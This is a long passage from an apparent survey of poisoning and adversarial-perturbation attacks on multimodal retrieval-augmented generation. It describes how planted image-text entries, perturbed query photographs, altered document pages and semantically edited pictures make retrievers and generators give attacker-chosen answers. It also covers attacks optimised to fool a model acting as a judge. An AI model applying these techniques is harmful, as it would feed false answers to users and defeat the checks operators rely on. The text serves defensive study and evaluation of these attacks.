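The first term compares the two images, and the second compares the two texts. The last two terms each compare an image with a text, and the modality gap keeps them small, so the ranking depends mostly on the first two.

The example is again the traveller who photographs a church and asks when it was built. The values below are invented but in the range that CLIP produces.

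| Entry | Image with image | Text with text | Two cross terms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: another photograph of the church, with its article | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.95 |
| Poisoned: unrelated picture, with the question and a false date | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Poisoned: the traveller's own photograph, with the question and a false date | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.40 |

The second entry includes the text of the question, a method that worked for PoisonedRAG, but it still ranks below the genuine entry. The third ranks well above the genuine entry, but the attacker needs the traveller's photograph to make it.

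### Poisoned-MRAG: the image gets the entry retrieved, the text supplies the answer

*Poisoned-MRAG*, later retitled *MRAG-Corrupter*, attacks one known photograph and question at a time. It uses PoisonedRAG's retrieval and generation conditions. The image in each poisoned entry is meant to meet the retrieval condition by bringing the entry close to the query, and the text is meant to meet the generation condition by stating the attacker's answer.

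The attack has two versions. The dirty-label version needs no access to the retriever. The attacker builds the entry by pairing the target photograph itself with the false text, so the text does not match the image. In the clean-label version, the attacker starts with a picture that fits the false text, then uses projected gradient descent to move its embedding towards the query's while barely changing how the picture looks. This requires white-box access to the retriever, but the entry looks consistent to anyone who checks the picture against its text.

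The main experiments used 50 queries for each of two knowledge bases, one with 481,782 entries from InfoSeek and the other with 335,135. For each query, the attacker planted five image-text pairs and the retriever returned three entries. The system gave the attacker's chosen answer for up to 98% of InfoSeek queries (49 of 50), and the attack did better than five comparison attacks.

Two features of the design favour the attacker. The attacker plants five pairs and the generator receives only three, so it may see no genuine evidence, as in PoisonedRAG. The attacker also knows the exact photograph in advance, which is plausible when many people upload the same picture, such as a shop's product image or a news photograph, but not when a traveller takes a new one. Adding another 100,000 pictures of other things to the knowledge base would hardly affect the attack, because a copy of the user's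 photograph has to outrank only the few entries that show the same object.

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) independently tested the clean-label version in *DSPrompt*, a study of a defence, and found a lower success rate. They ran the attack on InfoSeek with a CLIP-type retriever and the generator LLaVA-1.6. The poisoned entry ranked first for every query, but the generator gave the attacker's target answer for only 60%. Only 30% of answers matched those the same generator gave with a clean knowledge base, so at least 10% matched neither the clean answer nor the attacker's.

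In this test, the generator received the user's photograph and the retrieved captions, but not the retrieved images. The poisoned picture served only to get its caption into the prompt. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, the generator received only the pictures. A defence that inspects only images or only text would therefore miss the content that misleads the generator in one of these two systems.

*Poisoned-MRAG* also tested four defences and found each of limited use. Paraphrasing the question changes its wording but leaves the match between photographs as strong as before. Another defence removes duplicate entries, but an attacker can evade a check for exact copies by making each of the five pairs slightly different. Purification tries to clean perturbations out of images, but it has little to remove in the dirty-label version, whose image is an ordinary photograph. The fourth defence was a structural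 change to the system.

### PoisonedEye: one entry for a whole class of photographs

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, addresses the case where the attacker does not know which photograph a user will send. Its basic attack also targets one known query, but with a single planted entry. The extended version targets a class, such as all photographs of churches, so the attacker needs to know only what kind of picture users will send.

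The attacker collects example images of the class (Liu and colleagues used 60), averages their embeddings to find the class centre, and perturbs the poisoned image until its embedding lies near that centre. The geometry is the same as for the hubs in the previous section, but the cluster is tighter. If the images in a large class have an average cosine of $r$ with one another, the centre has a length of about $\sqrt r$, and an image whose embedding points in the same direction as the centre has an average cosine of about $\sqrt r$ with the members. For $r=0.75$ that is 0.87, so the poisoned image is closer to a typical church photograph than another church photograph is.

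The same formula suggests why an attacker would not target all photographs at once. Unrelated images have an average CLIP cosine of 0.47, so an image at the centre of all of them would average only 0.69. A genuine picture of the traveller's church, at 0.80 in the example above, would rank above that image. It would rank below an image at 0.87 unless it resembled the traveller's photograph very closely.

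Liu and colleagues re-ran the class attack on two standard image collections, Places365 (scenes such as kitchens and airfields) and ImageNet (objects and animals). The retriever searched two million image-text pairs from Wikipedia.

| Query photographs | Poisoned entry first | Poisoned entry in top three | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 82.3% | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| ImageNet | 71.4% | 88.8% | 62.7% |

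These rates probably overstate the danger to a system with good coverage of its subject. A photograph of somebody's kitchen has no matching Wikipedia article, so the poisoned entry competed mainly with pictures of other places. A museum assistant asked about objects in its own archive would usually have a much closer genuine match. Success also varied with the test's set-up, and was 66% in a smaller run on Places365 with 3,650 queries.

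Raising the number of planted entries from one to ten increased the attack's success rate on Places365 only from 81.2% to 82.8%. Entries aimed at the same centre tend to be retrieved for the same photographs, so extra ones reach few new queries.

The text in a class attack has to work for any image in the class and any question about it. A false construction date suits one church, but users may send photographs of hundreds of churches and ask different things about each. *PoisonedEye* therefore uses an instruction to the generator instead of a false fact. One example in *DSPrompt*, which trains its defence against attacks of this kind, tells the generator to reply "Sorry, I don't know." Such text is easy to recognise. Liang and colleagues, in *Vis-Poison*, passed samples of several attacks through a detector for malicious instructions and then a web fact-check, and the combination blocked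 every PoisonedEye text. To spread a particular falsehood about a whole class, an attacker would need a claim that fits every member, for instance that a manufacturer has recalled all its kettles. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Spa-VLM*, also attack classes of image-question pairs with adversarial images and misleading text. *FAIRP* later tests attacks on both single queries and categories.

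A different countermeasure targets the picture in the poisoned entry. Liu and colleagues added a small number of trained vectors to each layer of the retriever and left its original weights unchanged. During training, a simulated attacker kept making new poisoned entries against the current retriever, and the training pushed those entries down the ranking. Success for the class attack fell to 6.7% on Places365 and 4.4% on ImageNet. Success for the clean-label attack from *Poisoned-MRAG*, which the training had not included, fell from 60% to 12%. Queries took 1.85 times as long. The method works by making the encoder less sensitive to computed pixel changes, so it has no obvious way to stop the dirty-label attack, which uses the query photograph itself.

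### HV-Attack: altering the question's photograph

*HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) perturbs only the user's image and leaves the knowledge base unchanged. Every entry that the retriever returns is genuine but about a different subject. The attacker does not choose which wrong answer the system gives, and a scan of the knowledge base would not detect the attack.

The attack computes one perturbation for the image that the retriever sees and a separate one for the image that the generator sees, each limited to 8/255. It builds the retriever's perturbation in two stages:

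1. The attacker finds the database image least similar to the user's photograph and has a captioning model describe both. Gradient descent then moves the photograph's representation away from its own caption and towards the caption of the dissimilar image.
2. Starting from that result, the attacker adds the user's question to the representation. The perturbation now pushes it away from the text of the real query and towards a passage that belongs to the dissimilar image.

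For a photograph of a church, the second stage might pull the query towards a passage about skiing. Each stage runs for 50 steps. With $s_{\text{clean}}$ for the similarity to the true text and $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the similarity to the misleading text, the loss that both stages reduce amounts to

$$L=\max\left(s_{\text{clean}}-0.4\,s_{\text{ref}}+0.6,\;0\right)$$

The published formula puts vertical bars around the difference. If they denote an absolute value, the formula would stop rewarding the attack once the two terms were equal, so the version above follows the paper's written description instead.

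Luo and colleagues used X-Transfer for the generator's image. Other researchers had computed this perturbation in advance to work on any picture, so Luo and colleagues needed no access to the generators, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. They also tested X-Transfer alone for comparison, which helps to separate the effects of the two perturbations. In the table, recall is the share of questions for which at least one of five retrieved passages contains a correct answer. Each cell gives the result with no attack, with X-Transfer and with HV-Attack.

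| Question set and retriever | Recall (%) | Generator | Answer score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, standard CLIP | 50.6 / 48.1 / 14.0 | BLIP-2 | 38.5 / 33.0 / 28.4 |
| OK-VQA, fine-tuned CLIP | 74.6 / 72.7 / 31.8 | BLIP-2 | 41.3 / 35.5 / 28.8 |
| InfoSeek, SigLIP | 44.5 / 24.4 / 4.4 | BLIP-2 | 21.6 / 11.8 / 5.5 |
| InfoSeek, SigLIP | 44.5 / 24.4 / 4.4 | LLaVA | 32.0 / 19.9 / 12.5 |
| InfoSeek, larger CLIP | 43.3 / 13.5 / 2.3 | BLIP-2 | 20.4 / 5.1 / 3.3 |
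| InfoSeek, larger CLIP | 43.3 / 13.5 / 2.3 | LLaVA | 29.8 / 11.9 / 10.5 |

OK-VQA is a set of questions about everyday photographs that require outside knowledge. Luo and colleagues used its 5,046 test questions with 169,306 text passages. For InfoSeek they describe 1,000 questions, but the rates in their main table fit whole numbers of questions out of a total of 823.

Retrieval degraded far more than the answers did. On OK-VQA with the fine-tuned retriever, recall fell by 57% and BLIP-2's score by 30%, relative to their original values. LLaVA's score on OK-VQA fell only from 63.3% to 54.2%, probably because it could answer many of the questions without retrieval. The tables do not include its scores without retrieval, which would settle the point. Losing the right passage did much more harm on InfoSeek, where the questions cover more obscure facts.

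With the fine-tuned retriever, X-Transfer alone lowered BLIP-2's score by 5.7 points, and HV-Attack lowered it by a further 6.7. Both apply the same perturbation to the generator's image, so the further drop is roughly the effect of the attack on retrieval. Random noise barely reduced the fine-tuned retriever's performance, even at 64/255, eight times the attack's limit.

Running both stages reduced that retriever's recall to 31.8%, compared with 54.5% for the first stage alone and 37.7% for the second alone. The full attack had twice as many steps as either stage alone, which may account for some of the difference, though Luo and colleagues found that results had levelled off by about 50 steps. LMM Attack, a simpler method that pushes an image away from its own caption, reduced LLaVA's InfoSeek scores further than the full attack did, to 11.8% and 9.5%.

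### Who could alter the photograph

Most users have no reason to sabotage their own questions, so the attacker must usually alter the photograph before it reaches the system. A malicious camera app or browser extension could do this, or someone could publish a perturbed image and wait for other people to save it and ask about it. In some settings the user is the attacker. For example, a seller might perturb product photographs so that an automatic counterfeit check retrieves the wrong reference material.

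HV-Attack as tested fits few of these cases because it gives the retriever and the generator different versions of the same photograph, which a person who uploads one file cannot do. Someone who can alter data inside the software could, but they could probably also change the question or the answer directly. The attacker also needs access to the retriever's internals, and a suitable image and passage from the knowledge base.

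X-Transfer is the more practical threat because anyone can add its ready-made pattern to a single file without knowing which retriever the system uses. On InfoSeek with the larger CLIP, it cut recall from 43.3% to 13.5%. It lowered recall by only two points on the fine-tuned retriever, so a system's vulnerability may depend on whether its developers use a public encoder unchanged. Luo and colleagues did not test whether either perturbation survives the compression and resizing that most upload services apply.

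### What a dataset would need to test both kinds of attack

A dataset for testing altered entries needs, for each question, a photograph, the correct answer, the genuine entry that supports it, a poisoned entry and the attacker's target answer. It also needs several photographs of the same object, so that testers can build the poisoned entry from one and query the system with another. This would measure how far a result like the 98% in *Poisoned-MRAG* depends on the attacker knowing the exact photograph. For class attacks, the knowledge base should contain a close genuine match for every query, or the system will retrieve the poisoned entry too easily.

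To test altered queries, the dataset should include the original and perturbed photographs, the limit on pixel changes, and the name of the model used to compute the perturbation. The files should be stored without lossy compression, which could erase the perturbation, and testers should give the same file to the retriever and the generator. A copy of the original with random noise of the same size would serve as a control, and answers generated without retrieval would show which questions depend on it. The dataset should also include the code for making new perturbations, because one computed for one encoder may have little effect on another.

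Poisoning the knowledge base and perturbing the photograph can also interact, so tests should run each question with all four combinations of clean or poisoned knowledge base and clean or perturbed photograph. The perturbation might push the genuine entry out of the results and let in a poisoned entry that would otherwise rank too low to be retrieved. Or it might spoil the match between the user's photograph and the attacker's copy of it.

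## One altered page in a document collection: the "One Pic" study

When a system searches images of document pages, its entries have no captions for an attacker to falsify. The attacker has to alter the page image so that it gets retrieved and also misleads the generator. If the page is to look untouched, small pixel changes must do both. Shereen and colleagues tested how much damage a single altered page can do, in a study first posted in April 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

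The attacker in the "One Pic" study starts from an ordinary page that answers none of the users' questions, changes each colour value by at most 8/255, and adds the result to the collection. The attacker also needs a set of likely questions with their correct answers, and some pages of the same kind as those in the collection. An insider could probably gather all of this, but an outsider would have to guess the questions.

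### The combined loss

Take a company that stores its contracts as page images, and an attacker who wants the question "How much notice must a supplier give?" to get the answer "30 days" instead of "90 days". Let $I'$ be the altered page, $Q^+$ the questions the attacker has chosen, $Q^-$ the other questions in the stock, and $S$ the retriever's score. The attack uses projected gradient descent to reduce $\lambda_R\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_G\mathcal{L}_G$, where

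$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S(q,I')-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S(q,I')$$

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\sum_{q\in Q^+}\mathrm{CE}\left(G(q,C\cup I'),a_q^+\right)+\sum_{q\in Q^-}\mathrm{CE}\left(G(q,C\cup I'),a_q^-\right)$$

The first formula deals with the search. Its second sum has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the page scores higher for the notice question. Its first sum falls as the page scores lower for all other questions, and those low scores keep the page out of results where somebody might spot it.

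The second formula concerns the generator's answer. Cross-entropy (CE) is small when the generator $G$ is likely to write the given answer. One sum favours the attacker's answer $a_q^+$, here "30 days". The other favours the correct answer $a_q^-$ for every other question, in case the page is retrieved for those questions anyway. $C$ is the other $k-1$ pages that the generator receives, which the attacker draws at random from the stock.

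Most of the tests used $k=1$, which leaves $C$ empty. The altered page is therefore optimized without a genuine page beside it, which matters when the system retrieves more pages.

The loss also does not include the score of the genuine contract, which the altered page must beat to rank first. A retriever that gives correct pages very high scores is therefore harder to attack, even if the attacker raises the altered page's score just as much.

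In a targeted attack, $Q^+$ contains one or a few questions. In the universal attack, it contains every question, so the two sums over $Q^-$ disappear, leaving only the terms for attraction and the chosen answer. That answer is always "I will not reply to you!", so a successful page would stop the system from answering anybody.

### Collections, models and number of runs

Shereen and colleagues used two collections from the ViDoRe benchmarks. One has 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and 100 questions, each with exactly one relevant page. The other has 1,538 pages of corporate sustainability (ESG) reports and 52 questions, with an average of 2.5 relevant pages per question. Both are much smaller than ViDoRe's third version, which has 26,000 pages. The questions in the AI collection are synthetic. According to *DistilVDR* (2026), the language model Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the questions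 for half of the first version's datasets.

The study compared three retrievers, CLIP-L, GME and ColPali. CLIP-L is a large version of CLIP, a model that wasn't trained to search documents but had 7.2 million downloads in a month. GME is newer and was trained for several retrieval tasks, including page search. Like CLIP, it represents each page with a single vector. ColPali uses a separate vector for each of the 1,024 patches in a 32 × 32 grid on the page, as *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes. The generators, SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, are small, with about two to four billion parameters each.

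For the universal attack, the attacker optimised the page on 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 20%, which is 20 questions in the AI collection. The main targeted test used one question. Shereen and colleagues repeated every attack from five different starting pages, so a 60% retrieval rate in the single-question test means that three of the five pages were retrieved. A later section explains how little we can conclude from samples this small.

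### Results with full access to the models

The table gives the white-box retrieval results. Each range spans the results for the three generators. The choice of generator affects retrieval because the same pixels have to work against both the retriever and the generator.

| Collection and retriever | Right page first, no attack | One question: altered page first | One question: in top five | Universal: altered page first | Universal: in top five |
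|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, CLIP-L | 21% | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| AI, ColPali | 67% | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
| AI, GME | 58% | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |
| ESG, CLIP-L | 13% | 100% | 100% | 71–73% | 96–98% |
| ESG, ColPali | 48% | 100% | 100% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
| ESG, GME | 46% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 9–13% |

The universal attack worked well only against CLIP-L, which was a poor retriever for this task. Even without an attack, CLIP-L ranked the right page first for only about one question in five, which is too few to be useful for work such as searching a company's contracts. The study's summary that ColPali and GME never rank the universal page first is correct for the AI collection, but on the ESG reports ColPali did so two or three times in what works out to 55 attempts (11 test questions and five pages).

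The single-question attack succeeded against both of the better retrievers. On the ESG reports, all three retrievers ranked the altered page first in every run. None of them returned it for an unrelated question, so the page was also well hidden.

Targeting several questions at once was harder. When the attacker chose one question and the four closest to it in meaning, the altered page ranked first for 80–88% of them with CLIP-L, but for 12–24% with ColPali and GME. When the attacker chose two unrelated questions, with a separate false answer for each, the page ranked first for all of them with CLIP-L and for 40–60% with ColPali and GME.

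The generators were less resistant to the attack. Shereen and colleagues measured this by giving the generator only the altered page, whether or not the retriever would have returned it. They used a separate text encoder to score the answer's similarity to the one the attacker wanted, with 1 meaning the same words. The universal page scored 0.96 or more with CLIP-L and GME, so nearly every answer was the refusal. With ColPali it scored between 0.44 and 0.97.

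The single-question scores are harder to interpret because even an ineffective attack can score well above zero. Altered pages built for different models, which should have had no effect, still scored 0.46, probably because a true and a false answer to the same question share much of their wording. GME's 0.97–1.00 is clearly a success, but the 0.55 for ColPali with InternVL3 is barely above that baseline. Shereen and colleagues attribute such weak results to the difficulty of balancing the two objectives. The fixed weights, 2 for retrieval and 1 for generation, may also have contributed. A ColPali score adds up one match for each part of the question, so it can be many times larger than a cosine similarity, and the same weights would then favour retrieval much more strongly.

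### Results without full access

The study tried several kinds of attacker who lack the real models. Some computed the page on substitutes. Others asked GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw an image that the system would retrieve for the question and that would lead to the false answer. These are the single-question results on the AI collection:

| What the attacker used | Altered page first | In top five | Similarity to attacker's answer |
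|---|---|---|---|
| A set of models that included the real ones | 0–100% | 20–100% | 0.47–0.81 |
| Right retriever, wrong generator | 76% | 98% | 0.45 |
| Wrong retriever, right generator | 0% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Neither model right | 0% | 0% | 0.46–0.47 |
| Image drawn by Gemini | 60–100% | 100% | 0.40–0.55 |
| Image drawn by GPT-5 | 20–40% | 40% | 0.63–0.88 |

Each half of the attack worked only on the model the attacker had computed it for. Optimising against several substitute models at once did not help unless the real models were among them. Even then, the universal page ranked first for only 7% of questions with CLIP-L, and for none with the other two.

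The drawn images worked because they contained readable text, which both the retriever and the generator can process. Text looks ordinary on a document page, so this crude method is harder to notice there than in a photograph archive. Retrievers returned Gemini's images more often than GPT-5's, but GPT-5's were better at producing the false answer. Given the 0.46 floor, most of Gemini's images probably did not change the answer. The method failed against groups of neighbouring questions and in the universal attack. It was also not quite black-box, because the published prompt names the question set, the retriever and the generator.

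The lack of transfer may be particular to this kind of attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on several public CLIP models and used them successfully on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Success rates in tests of mistaken identity and filter evasion were between 22% and 100%. Those perturbations made a model see something else in the picture, such as a different person. They also note that perturbations meant to make a model follow instructions or break its rules transfer unreliably. Forcing the exact sentence "I will not reply to you!" is closer to this second kind. Perturbations computed on substitute models might work better for an attacker who only wanted the generator to misread a figure on a page, but the "One Pic" study did not test this.

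### Why one page could match every question in CLIP-L

Shereen and colleagues explain the universal results by the geometry of the embeddings, which they mapped in two dimensions for each retriever. In CLIP-L's map, the questions cluster away from the pages, as the modality gap would suggest. A page moved into that cluster becomes a hub, like the photographs that Zhang and colleagues altered. In the maps for ColPali and GME, questions and pages mix, and most questions lie next to the page that answers them. No single point is close to all the questions, and wherever the attacker puts the altered page, genuine pages are closer to most of them.

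The explanation fits the results, though maps of this kind distort distances and cannot prove it. The study also looked at ColPali's scoring rule, MaxSim, which takes the best-matching patch for each part of the question. Suppose the rule averaged over the patches instead. For question vectors $q_i$ and the $n$ patch vectors $d_j$ of a page,

$$\sum_i\frac{1}{n}\sum_j q_i\cdot d_j=\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)\cdot\bar d$$

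where $\bar d$ is the average patch. The whole page then counts as one vector, and the attacker is back to moving a single point towards a cluster. An invented example shows the difference. A question has two words, whose vectors are at right angles. The genuine page has ten patches, of which one matches the first word exactly, one matches the second and eight are blank. On the attacker's page, all ten patches point halfway between the two words.

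| Scoring rule | Genuine page | Attacker's page |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSim | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 |
| Average | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 |

MaxSim explains some of ColPali's resistance to the universal page. When Shereen and colleagues replaced MaxSim with an average, the page ranked first for 25% of questions instead of none. A softened maximum gave 15%, and averaging all the vectors before comparing them gave 5%. But GME does not use MaxSim and never ranked the universal page first either. Training for page search, which both models had and CLIP-L lacked, is probably the larger factor.

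### How far ColPali's resistance goes

An earlier attack with a universal page did work against ColPali. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, studied retrieval alone and allowed visible changes to the page. They optimised a page on about 30,000 training questions for 3,000 steps, compared with 250 steps in the later study. In a collection of 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages, the altered page came first for 10.3% of unseen questions and reached the top ten for 26.4%. They also added a page optimised only on Wikipedia questions to ViDoRe's AI collection, where ColPali placed it in the top five for 12% of questions, about twice the rate in the table above.

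The comparison is not exact, since the two studies used slightly different versions of ColPali and the page in the earlier study did not have to influence a generator. Still, it suggests that the 0% result depends on the attack's limits as much as on the retriever. Shereen and colleagues chose a budget of 8/255 because their attack on CLIP-L with SmolVLM became almost perfect at that point, but a budget just large enough for the easiest target may be too small for a harder one.

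For a known group of ten similar questions, Zhuang and colleagues got the altered page into first place every time, with both retrievers they tested. One of their methods shrinks the original page slightly and changes only the pixels in a margin around it. A margin setting of 3% was enough to put the page in the top five for every question in the group. Computing one altered page for ColPali took about 20 minutes on a single H100 processor.

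Shereen and colleagues did not test whether their attack still works after the altered pages are compressed. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) provides some evidence from a related setting, in which perturbed figures in research papers raise an AI reviewer's scores. Resizing and JPEG compression together cut the average increase from 12.2 points to 8.9, so most of the effect remained.

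### Retrieving five pages, and rewording the question

The simplest defence in the study is to retrieve five pages instead of one, so that the model also receives genuine pages. This stopped the original attack completely. With CLIP-L and SmolVLM, the similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's fell from 1.00 to −0.05 in the targeted test and from 0.93 to −0.02 in the universal test. The altered page was still among the five, but the attacker had designed it to work as the only page retrieved.

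The attacker can adapt by optimising the page together with four others drawn from a tenth of the collection. Against CLIP-L this brought the similarity back to 0.57 and 0.54. Against ColPali and GME it stayed near zero. Shereen and colleagues conclude that retrieving more pages does not guarantee robustness, which is fair. Their own figures nevertheless make it look like a worthwhile precaution for a system with a modern retriever, especially since it also raises the share of questions for which ColPali finds a relevant page from 67% to 98%. An attacker who plants several pages would weaken it. (The published figures for this defence include a similarity of 0.98 for the universal page with ColPali and one retrieved page. This contradicts the main results, where ColPali never ranked that page first, and is probably a mistake.)

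Rewording the questions had little effect on retrieval, except with ColPali in the targeted test, where the altered page came first in one run out of five instead of two or three. Rewording did move some answers away from the attacker's. With CLIP-L and InternVL3, the targeted similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.59, although the study describes this measure as unchanged.

### A model as judge, and an attack trained against it

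The other defence uses a vision-language model as a judge. After the system answers, the judge outputs yes or no for each of three questions: whether the answer is relevant to the user's question, whether the retrieved pages are relevant to that question, and whether the answer agrees with the pages. A system could withhold any answer that fails.

Shereen and colleagues used each of the three generators as a judge. They then trained new altered pages with an extra loss term that rewards a "yes" from the judge. This is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. The table shows the range of rates at which the judge answered "yes" across the three questions and both targeted and universal attacks.

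| Judge | Ordinary attack | Attack trained against other judges | Attack trained against this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0–1% | 0–1% | 79–89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1–3% | 1–3% | 99–100% |
| SmolVLM | 5–63% | 6–63% | 99–100% |

Two of the three judges caught almost every ordinary attack. The third, SmolVLM, approved between 22% and 63% of ordinary targeted attacks, depending on the question. All three approved most of the attacks trained against them.

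A system might require a yes to all three questions. For the targeted attack trained against InternVL3, the separate approval rates were 87%, 79% and 86%. The failure rates add up to 13 + 21 + 14 = 48 points, so at least 52% of attempts passed all three, even if no attempt failed more than one question. These rates only cover the judge's approval, and the search must retrieve the altered page before the judge sees it.

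The judge fails because it examines the same pixels that the attacker controls, so the attacker can include it in the optimisation as one more model. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, likewise used perturbations of the same size to raise the scores that models give to images. The answer-relevance check could avoid this problem, because its published prompt contains only the question and the answer, and pixel changes cannot influence a judge that never receives the image. The high approval rate on that check suggests that the tests supplied the page anyway, or that the retrained page produced different answers. A text-only judge ought to notice that "I will not reply to you!" does not answer a question about notice periods, but it would not catch a plausible false answer such as "30 days".

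Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge does not improve robustness. That seems too strong, because attacks trained against one judge did not fool the others, and an attacker who did not know which judge a system used would usually have failed. But an operator cannot count on keeping the choice secret, since there are techniques for identifying a model from its output. The results also cover only attacked pages, where even a judge that rejected nearly everything would do well, so they do not show how many correct answers a strict judge would block.

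### What a stored set of attack pages can test

If someone had published the study's ordinary attack pages as a test set, a developer who tried InternVL3 as a judge on them would have measured an approval rate of at most 1% and could have reported a nearly perfect defence. But the rate is at least 79% for pages made with that judge in mind. The developer could not have discovered this from the test set, because its pages date from before the defence.

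*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same gap when testing defences for text-based agents. With one model, the strongest attack from a fixed set succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. With a second model, the difference was 11.5 points. Bundling an adaptive attack with the test set would not solve the problem either. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although almost all of them had already been tested against some adaptive attack. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that testing each defence requires an attack designed for it by hand.

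A fixed set of pages can also make a new retriever look safe. In February 2026 the top model on the ViDoRe V3 leaderboard came from *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a family of retrievers that compare many vectors per page, as ColPali does. Pages computed for CLIP-L would probably have a success rate near zero against it. Those pages had a success rate of zero against ColPali and GME, but an attacker with access to either of those models could get a page ranked first for a chosen question. A low success rate on stored pages could therefore mean that the retriever is robust, or only that it differs from the one the pages were computed for.

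High attack success rates on a fixed set are more informative than low ones, because a system that fails on old pages made for other models would surely fail on new ones. Test sets can use this by including several attacks per question and counting the question as safe only if the system resists all of them, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends for images. If one attack succeeds on 30 questions out of 100 and another on a different 30, the system has failed on 60.

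Pages with readable false text should remain useful longer than pages whose pixels were optimised against a retriever. Gemini's images reached the top five with all three retrievers without being optimised against any of them, and a later retriever that processes page text better may rank them even higher.

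## Plausible false pictures: Vis-Poison

Pixel changes computed for one document retriever had no effect on another, while pages with readable false text worked better because any competent model can read them. Vis-Poison (Liang, Chen and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP 2026) applies the same principle to photographs. The attacker makes a semantic edit to a picture so that it plainly shows something untrue, then adds it to the knowledge base without controlling any text. The attack relies on the generator reporting what the picture shows.

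One Vis-Poison question is about the colour of the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester. The real ones are red, but the false picture shows them as black. The rest of the picture still shows the pub, so a retriever is likely to return it. In a gradient attack, changes to the same pixels must satisfy both the retrieval condition and the generation condition, which can conflict. Here the original photograph already mostly meets the retrieval condition, so the attacker can concentrate on the generation condition.

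### Planner, editor and verifier

The attacker starts with a question, its correct answer, a genuine picture that supports that answer, and a wrong answer. Three models then work in a loop:

1. The planner, a vision-language model, writes a detailed editing instruction. It looks for the smallest change that would make the wrong answer true, and specifies what must stay as it is. It may alter a sign or number that already belongs to the scene, but may not add captions or floating text.
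2. An image editor carries out the instruction.
3. The verifier, Gemma 4-31B, checks whether the new picture clearly supports the wrong answer. If not, it explains why, and the planner revises the instruction.

The loop never queries the retriever or the generator under attack, so the attacker can try the same file on any system. This makes the attack more strictly black-box than the versions of MM-MEPA and "One Pic" that were described as black-box.

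Liang and colleagues tested what the planner and the verifier contribute, using 180 attempts. The verifier accepted 134 pictures from the full method, but only 105 when a fixed instruction replaced the planner's. Without the verifier, all 180 pictures went to the generator, and the share that made GPT-5.4 give the attacker's answer fell from 73.9% to 60.0%. If the 134 accepted pictures are among the 180, then 99 of them succeeded, compared with only 9 of the 46 rejected ones. The verifier is therefore quite good at spotting pictures that will not work. A real attacker could discard those pictures too, so the filtering doesn't make the attack less realistic, but it leaves some questions without a usable picture.

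### Why a caption can miss the edit

Liang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of captions with a picture of a rooster whose toes the editor has altered. A captioning model describes the rooster but leaves out the toes, so the caption does not reveal the edit. But a user who asks about the toes directs the generator to the false part of the picture.

This matters most in systems that search captions instead of images. These systems caption each picture when it arrives, before anyone has asked a question, so the caption may omit details that matter later. The genuine and false pictures may then get the same caption and the same score, as with the two boathouses. A shared-space retriever compares the picture itself with the question, but altering one detail moves the embedding of a whole scene only slightly.

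### The pictures and the collections

Vis-Poison started with 6,046 candidate questions from WebQA and produced 4,416 verified false pictures, so about 27% of the candidates yielded none. It classifies each picture by type of edit, of which there are nine, and by whether its question is easy or hard. The main tests use 1,260 pictures, 140 of each type, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

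They then mixed these pictures with 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 ordinary photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, two standard image collections. The table shows how often the retriever returned the false picture when the photographs came from COCO. The captioning model varied in the caption-based system, and the retriever varied in the shared-space system.

| System | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 30,000 images |
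|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| Captions by GPT-5.4 | 89.1% | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| Captions by Kimi-K2.6 | 92.5% | 84.1% | 79.1% |
| Shared space, CLIP | 88.65% | 74.60% | 66.75% |
| Shared space, SigLIP | 92.62% | 82.14% | 76.75% |
| Shared space, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.60% | 88.57% | 84.05% |

Retrievers return the false picture less often as the collection grows, with no sign of levelling off. CLIP's rate dropped by 14 points when the collection grew tenfold and by another 8 when it then tripled. On a logarithmic scale, a tripling is slightly less than half of a tenfold increase, so the decline was, if anything, speeding up. WebQA's own pool has 600,000 images, according to Chang and colleagues, 20 times as many as the largest collection tested here. The newest retriever's rate fell least, and it returned the false picture most often at every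 collection size. It is better at recognizing what a picture shows, which helps the attacker because the false picture is about the subject of the question.

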